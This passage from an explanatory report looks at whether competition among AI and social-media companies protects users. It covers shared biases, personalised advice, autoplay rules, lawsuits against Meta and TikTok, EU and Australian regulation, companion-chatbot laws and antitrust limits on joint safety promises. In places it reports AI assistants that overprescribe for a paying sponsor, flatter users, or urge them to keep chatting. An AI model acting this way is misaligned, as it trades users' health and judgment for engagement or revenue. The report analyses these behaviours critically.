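The protection disappears if all providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose neither company makes drugs, but a pharmacy chain pays both of them for every prescription, and each payment is worth 15 to them. When a patient needs no drug, honest advice is worth only 10 to each company (the value it places on the patient's health). Neither company gains by being honest, so the doctor can only choose between two assistants that overprescribe.

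Many of the harms in earlier cases come from shared biases. If every company earns money from the time users spend with its assistant, no weighted average of the companies' interests will remove the preference for longer conversations. Cooper and Arnao similarly argue that competitors funded by advertising all have the same incentives. Adding another company with the same business model would not help, but one that charges for results might.

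Companies may also come to share biases because they use the same models. In an example from *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), two platforms choose from a common pool of models. At first they choose different models, each suited to some users, and average user welfare is 0.85. When a third model that performs well for everyone becomes available, both switch to it and welfare falls to 0.84. The drop is tiny, but the example shows that adding a model to the pool can leave users with less choice of products.

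The other crucial requirement is that users judge the advisers correctly. The doctor has to know which assistant leads to better prescriptions, not just which one sounds more confident. A hospital that tests several products and tracks its patients' outcomes can realistically know this. Someone asking about a quarrel with a friend is much less likely to judge correctly, since many people in the sycophancy experiments described flattering replies as objective. The two studies reach such different conclusions mainly because El and Zou's audience rewards whatever sounds best, while the user in Collina and colleagues' model rewards what works best.

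The model also leaves out the reward for winning a customer. Its companies care only about what the user ends up doing, even if the user chose a rival's assistant. Subscription fees would give them another reason to make their assistants useful if users judge assistants well, or impressive-sounding if they judge badly.

### Personalised advice and one model for everyone

An adviser that suits one user may not suit another. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to many users with different preferences. They find that competition protects users more reliably when companies can give each person a different version of their assistant.

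A simplified version of their proof has two investors, and two AI companies that know which share will rise. Company 1 gains 1 if investor 1 buys the right share and 2 if investor 2 stays out of the market. Company 2 gains 1 if investor 2 buys the right share and 2 if investor 1 stays out. Without advice, neither investor buys anything.

If each company must give everyone the same advice, both may say nothing useful. Each then gains 2, because the investor it wants to keep out stays out. A company that revealed the right share would inform both investors and gain only 1, so neither has a reason to reveal it first, even though both investors would benefit.

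With personalised advice, company 1 can inform investor 1 without informing investor 2, and company 2 can do the reverse. Each company gains 1 by informing its preferred investor, whatever the other does. Both investors therefore learn the right share, and each company ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over autoplay, but here it benefits users.

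Open-weight models fall into the less protected group, because everyone who downloads one gets the same model. The same applies to models that developers reach through an anonymous service. Collina and colleagues show only that a bad outcome is possible, not that such models usually give bad advice. They also find conditions that rule out a bad outcome. One is that every company's interests are a weighted sum of its users' interests and each company can reveal everything it knows.

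Personalisation also makes it harder to check whether an assistant is any good. In the model, each user knows exactly how well their own version performs, but in practice people rely on reviews and independent tests. A tester with a new account may not get the same answers as a user whose assistant remembers a year of conversations. Memory can also make sycophancy worse, so reviewers may never see the version that flatters a user most.

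## Rules and agreements that bind all competitors

Competition between AI companies protects users poorly when all the companies share a bias or when users can't tell which product serves them best. A shared rule does not depend on users choosing well. It also removes the advantage a less careful rival would gain, as long as the rule covers that rival and someone enforces it.

Suppose three video platforms each get 30 hours a month from a typical user. If one platform drops autoplay and its rivals don't, it loses ten of those hours. Each rival gains three, and the user spends the other four sleeping or doing something else. If a rival has to drop autoplay too, the first platform gets three hours back.

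| Platforms the rule covers | Change for each covered platform | Change for each uncovered platform |
|---|---|---|
| One | −10 hours | +3 hours |
| Two | −7 hours | +6 hours |
| All three | −4 hours | – |

When the rule covers more platforms, each company that obeys it loses fewer hours of use, and the rule works better for users. But each platform still loses four hours when the rule covers all three. In the earlier autoplay game, both companies would have earned more if neither had used the feature. Here autoplay also takes time from sleep, so the companies have a reason to oppose even a rule that treats them all alike.

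If one platform ignores the rule and nobody punishes it, the other two are in the same position as if the rule had never covered that platform. Companies that obeyed Belgium's loot box ban or the UK industry's code faced this problem.

### Lawsuits against Meta and TikTok

Lawsuits can make harmful design expensive, though each one binds only the companies involved. Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that New Mexico jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps. A Los Angeles jury then awarded $6 million against Meta and Google, and a judge later refused to overturn the award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

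In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay New Mexico another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. The total of $942 million was about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit, and its share price barely moved, according to figures in Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). But New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, and if every state won the same amount per resident, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion.

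Biedscheid also told Meta to cap the time people under 17 spend on its apps, limit how its chatbots interact with children and improve its age checks. He did not order changes to its algorithms. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) explains that he saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. American courts may therefore find it easier to limit how long teenagers use a feed than to change what the feed recommends. Meta said it would appeal.

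Meta had much more at stake in the Oakland trial, where it could have owed as much as $1.4 trillion if the trial had continued, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026). The proposed settlement, which needed the judge's approval, adds curbs on push notifications to the time limits described earlier, PBS reports. It also lets an independent auditor see internal information and speak directly to the state attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Nobody had comparable access under the UK loot box code.

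In September, TikTok settled with Alabama just before trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that teenagers in the state will get a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. TikTok will also prompt them to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, let them choose a feed that isn't personalised, and bar filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. The lawsuit produced a restriction that staff at Meta, a rival, had failed to win from Mark Zuckerberg, who refused in 2020 to ban similar filters permanently.

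These settlements bring Alabama closer to the separate limits that work best in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but their limits are loose. A teenager could spend two hours on Meta's apps and another two on TikTok, and neither settlement binds YouTube or Snapchat. TikTok's promises apply only in Alabama, which has about 1.5% of the US population. The state could receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements with TikTok, so it has a financial interest in the terms spreading.

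### What the EU wants TikTok to change

European regulators can act before an injured user sues. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, applied this duty to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations.

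The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It thought users could dismiss TikTok's time-management tools too easily, and that parental controls took too much time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the global revenue of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance made the $186 billion it reportedly hoped to make in 2025.

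Five months later, the Commission made a similar case against TikTok's main rival, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports. If both cases lead to binding decisions, neither company needs to worry about losing users to the other by complying. Until then, a company that removes infinite scroll early reduces its risk of a fine but may lose users to a rival that waits.

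On 6 November the Commission issued its third preliminary finding of the year against TikTok, this time over "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want to see instead of how long they watch.

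A rule about recommendations is harder to enforce than one about autoplay, because anyone can check whether the next video starts by itself. TikTok says it breaks up runs of similar videos, but Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company does not state in its risk report how much repetition it allows. TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules as evidence that its safeguards work. Those figures don't measure how often it shows someone a fifth permitted video on the same subject.

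TikTok may have better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that the company had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent such repetition, using them as a comparison group. A regulator with those results could see how much the changes reduced repetition and viewing time.

The Commission has also proposed two new laws. The KIDS Act, introduced in September, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to choose what they recommend to children. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither was law as of 11 November, and *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU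 Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that Parliament and member states had not yet taken positions on the second proposal.

The Digital Fairness Act would be a general consumer law, so it could apply to companies too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. The Commission estimates that it would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each EU resident. The estimate includes lost time.

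An off switch may achieve little if few people use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Far more Instagram users hid like counts when hiding them was the default, which supports the objection. A rule that switches addictive features off by default would probably protect far more people and still let others turn them back on.

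### Australia's minimum age

Australia has restricted who may use social media instead of how platforms design it. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. The law initially applied to ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X.

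The government originally planned to exempt YouTube, partly because of its educational videos. TikTok complained that this would give one competitor special treatment, and the government dropped the exemption in July 2025. TikTok had a commercial reason to complain, but it was right that teenagers barred from TikTok could have watched similar videos on YouTube Shorts. Teenagers can still watch YouTube without an account, although YouTube warned that they would then lose the parental controls attached to supervised accounts.

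A common age limit may also help teenagers who would rather leave social media together than alone, like the university students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment. Fear of missing out could be at least as strong at 14 as it is at university. The benefit depends on most of a teenager's friends leaving too, so widespread evasion would weaken it.

In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. Platforms therefore acted on a large scale, but some children had several accounts and others had stopped using theirs. The figure does not measure how many children lost all access or how many opened new accounts with a false age.

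There were also early signs of movement to other services. Lemon8, a photo and video app also owned by ByteDance, and Yope, a photo-sharing app, became popular downloads around the time the law took effect. The head of eSafety said in January that downloads of alternative apps had risen but their use had not. Teenagers may have tried these apps and found that their friends weren't there. A slower move is still possible, since only a few weeks had passed, and a count of app use would miss time spent in messaging groups or games, many of which the law exempts.

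Researchers could measure diversion properly by tracking the phone use of Australians just under and just over 16, starting before the law took effect. The comparison would understate the law's effect, because a 16-year-old may also use Instagram less after younger friends leave it.

### Laws for companion chatbots

Governments have started to write rules for companion chatbots. The table compares two US state laws with a draft rule that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. The final version of China's rule took effect in July 2026.

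| | New York | California | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Final rule in July 2026 |
| Reminders | All users are told at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Known minors get a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Users get a suggestion to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | Companies must detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services | Companies must have a similar procedure and publish it | A person must take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide |
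| Attachment | No specific limit | No specific limit | Companies may not aim to make users dependent or obstruct users who want to leave |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Government regulators |

The American laws mainly set a minimum standard for emergencies. This is useful because a company can no longer save money or make its chatbot seem less intrusive by leaving out a suicide procedure. But the laws do little about ordinary engagement. A reminder every three hours would never appear in a 15-minute chat, yet in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, appeals to stay worked in chats that short. Reminding users that they are talking to software may also change little, since knowing this did not protect people from flattery in Cheng and colleagues' study.

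An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed the requirement. The governor vetoed a separate bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, saying it could amount to a ban. Companies in California can therefore still use features that prolong conversations, and each still has a reason to match its rivals.

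California's law covers any companion chatbot available in the state, wherever its maker is based. It exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game. The law defines companion chatbots partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs, so it may also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. A narrower definition would let a company avoid the law by calling its companion an assistant.

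The early effects of the American laws are hard to isolate. Character.AI announced its restriction on teenagers about two weeks after California's governor signed the law, but the law did not require such a restriction, and the company was also under other legal pressure.

China's rule had a more obvious effect. Three large companies withdrew their companion apps, and none could gain from the others' withdrawal by keeping a similar app open. But people who valued their companions lost them, and Replika's users had already shown how distressing that can be. Chinese users can also use an open-weight model to run a companion on their own computer, where a regulator is unlikely to notice it. This takes some technical skill, so it is probably a much smaller gap than leaving a large company out of the rule would be.

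### Why antitrust law may forbid a joint promise

Companies could try to bind each other without waiting for a government, but the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three video platforms agreed to drop autoplay, each would be promising not to compete on a feature that some users like. A court could treat this as a restraint of trade even if the companies' motives were good.

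The US Supreme Court took a strict view of such motives in a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned engineers from competing on price until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The court struck down the ban and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A company defending a joint limit on engagement would therefore need a different argument from the claim that competition makes products harmful, even though that is the main reason it would want the limit.

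American broadcasters once had an agreement much like this, an industry code that limited how much advertising television stations showed in an hour. The government sued in 1979, arguing that the code raised the price of advertising time. In 1982 a federal court found one of the code's other advertising rules illegal, and the broadcasters gave up the limits in a settlement. Viewers probably liked fewer advertisements, but the advertisers were the paying customers.

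The same problem has now arisen in AI. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). If the companies did agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers could be paying the same price for a worse product.

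Companies can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to one, since each may decide independently to be more careful, even if it knows its rivals are thinking the same way. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, including laws that would restrict them all. The subscribers would therefore need to show that the companies had committed to each other to slow down. Public statements can be part of the evidence, because a company can use them to signal that it will slow down if its rivals do.

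Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation if lawyers advise companies to avoid discussing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. They could both be right, since companies can already publish test results or adopt stricter rules on their own. An agreement would be most useful when a company will restrain itself only if a rival does too, but making restraint conditional in this way also carries more legal risk.

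In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance can reassure companies that sharing a test for sycophancy is legal. It is less likely to protect an agreement to delay a product, and it does not stop private customers from suing.

In 1990, Congress gave the television industry a three-year antitrust exemption to develop joint guidelines on violence, and the main networks adopted shared standards in 1992. A similarly narrow exemption for AI could let companies agree on safety tests or protections for children while leaving prices and release dates to competition. It would not address the concern that competition over release dates is itself dangerous.

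Joint promises also deserve suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to hold back technology that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. AI companies with an antitrust exemption could similarly agree on weak safety standards and present them as the best anyone can do. This would be harder to hide if government officials attended the talks and published the results.

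Settlements with public authorities avoid part of the problem, because each company can expect its rival to face similar terms without having agreed on them with that rival. Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar limits for teenagers, but its binding promise is to the states. TikTok made its promise separately, to Alabama.

### Small companies and features people value

A common rule can also weaken competition by costing small companies more per user. Suppose age checks and audits cost any platform $5 million a year. A platform with 100 million users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 500,000 pays $10. A large company may accept a costly rule partly because it expects smaller rivals to struggle. Lawsuits have a similar effect, because a $6 million verdict that Meta could easily afford could close a small forum. Techdirt has often criticised Meta, but its *Everyone Cheering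 The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) urged people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they were supporting.

Losing a small rival can harm people who never used it. In Banchio and colleagues' model, even an entrant with no users can restrain the incumbent. If the cost of compliance drives that entrant out, the incumbent can add harmful content again unless the rule itself prevents it, as a cap on such content would. A rule that only required paperwork would not prevent it.

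Exempting small companies lowers their costs but gives users unregulated alternatives. Under the Digital Services Act, a small app that attracts people by being more addictive can grow a lot before it reaches the threshold for the strictest duties. A high threshold would be riskier for companion chatbots, because an app with only a few thousand teenage users can do serious harm.

Some rules would also take away features that people reasonably want. Some participants in the Netflix study valued autoplay, and most adults who use a companion app chose it knowingly. The case for a ban is stronger when the users are children, when the harm is severe, or when the feature offers users little, as with appeals to stay after a goodbye. In other cases, a default shared by all competitors may be enough. When Instagram hid like counts by default, most people turned them back on, so people who want a feature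 can often find the setting.
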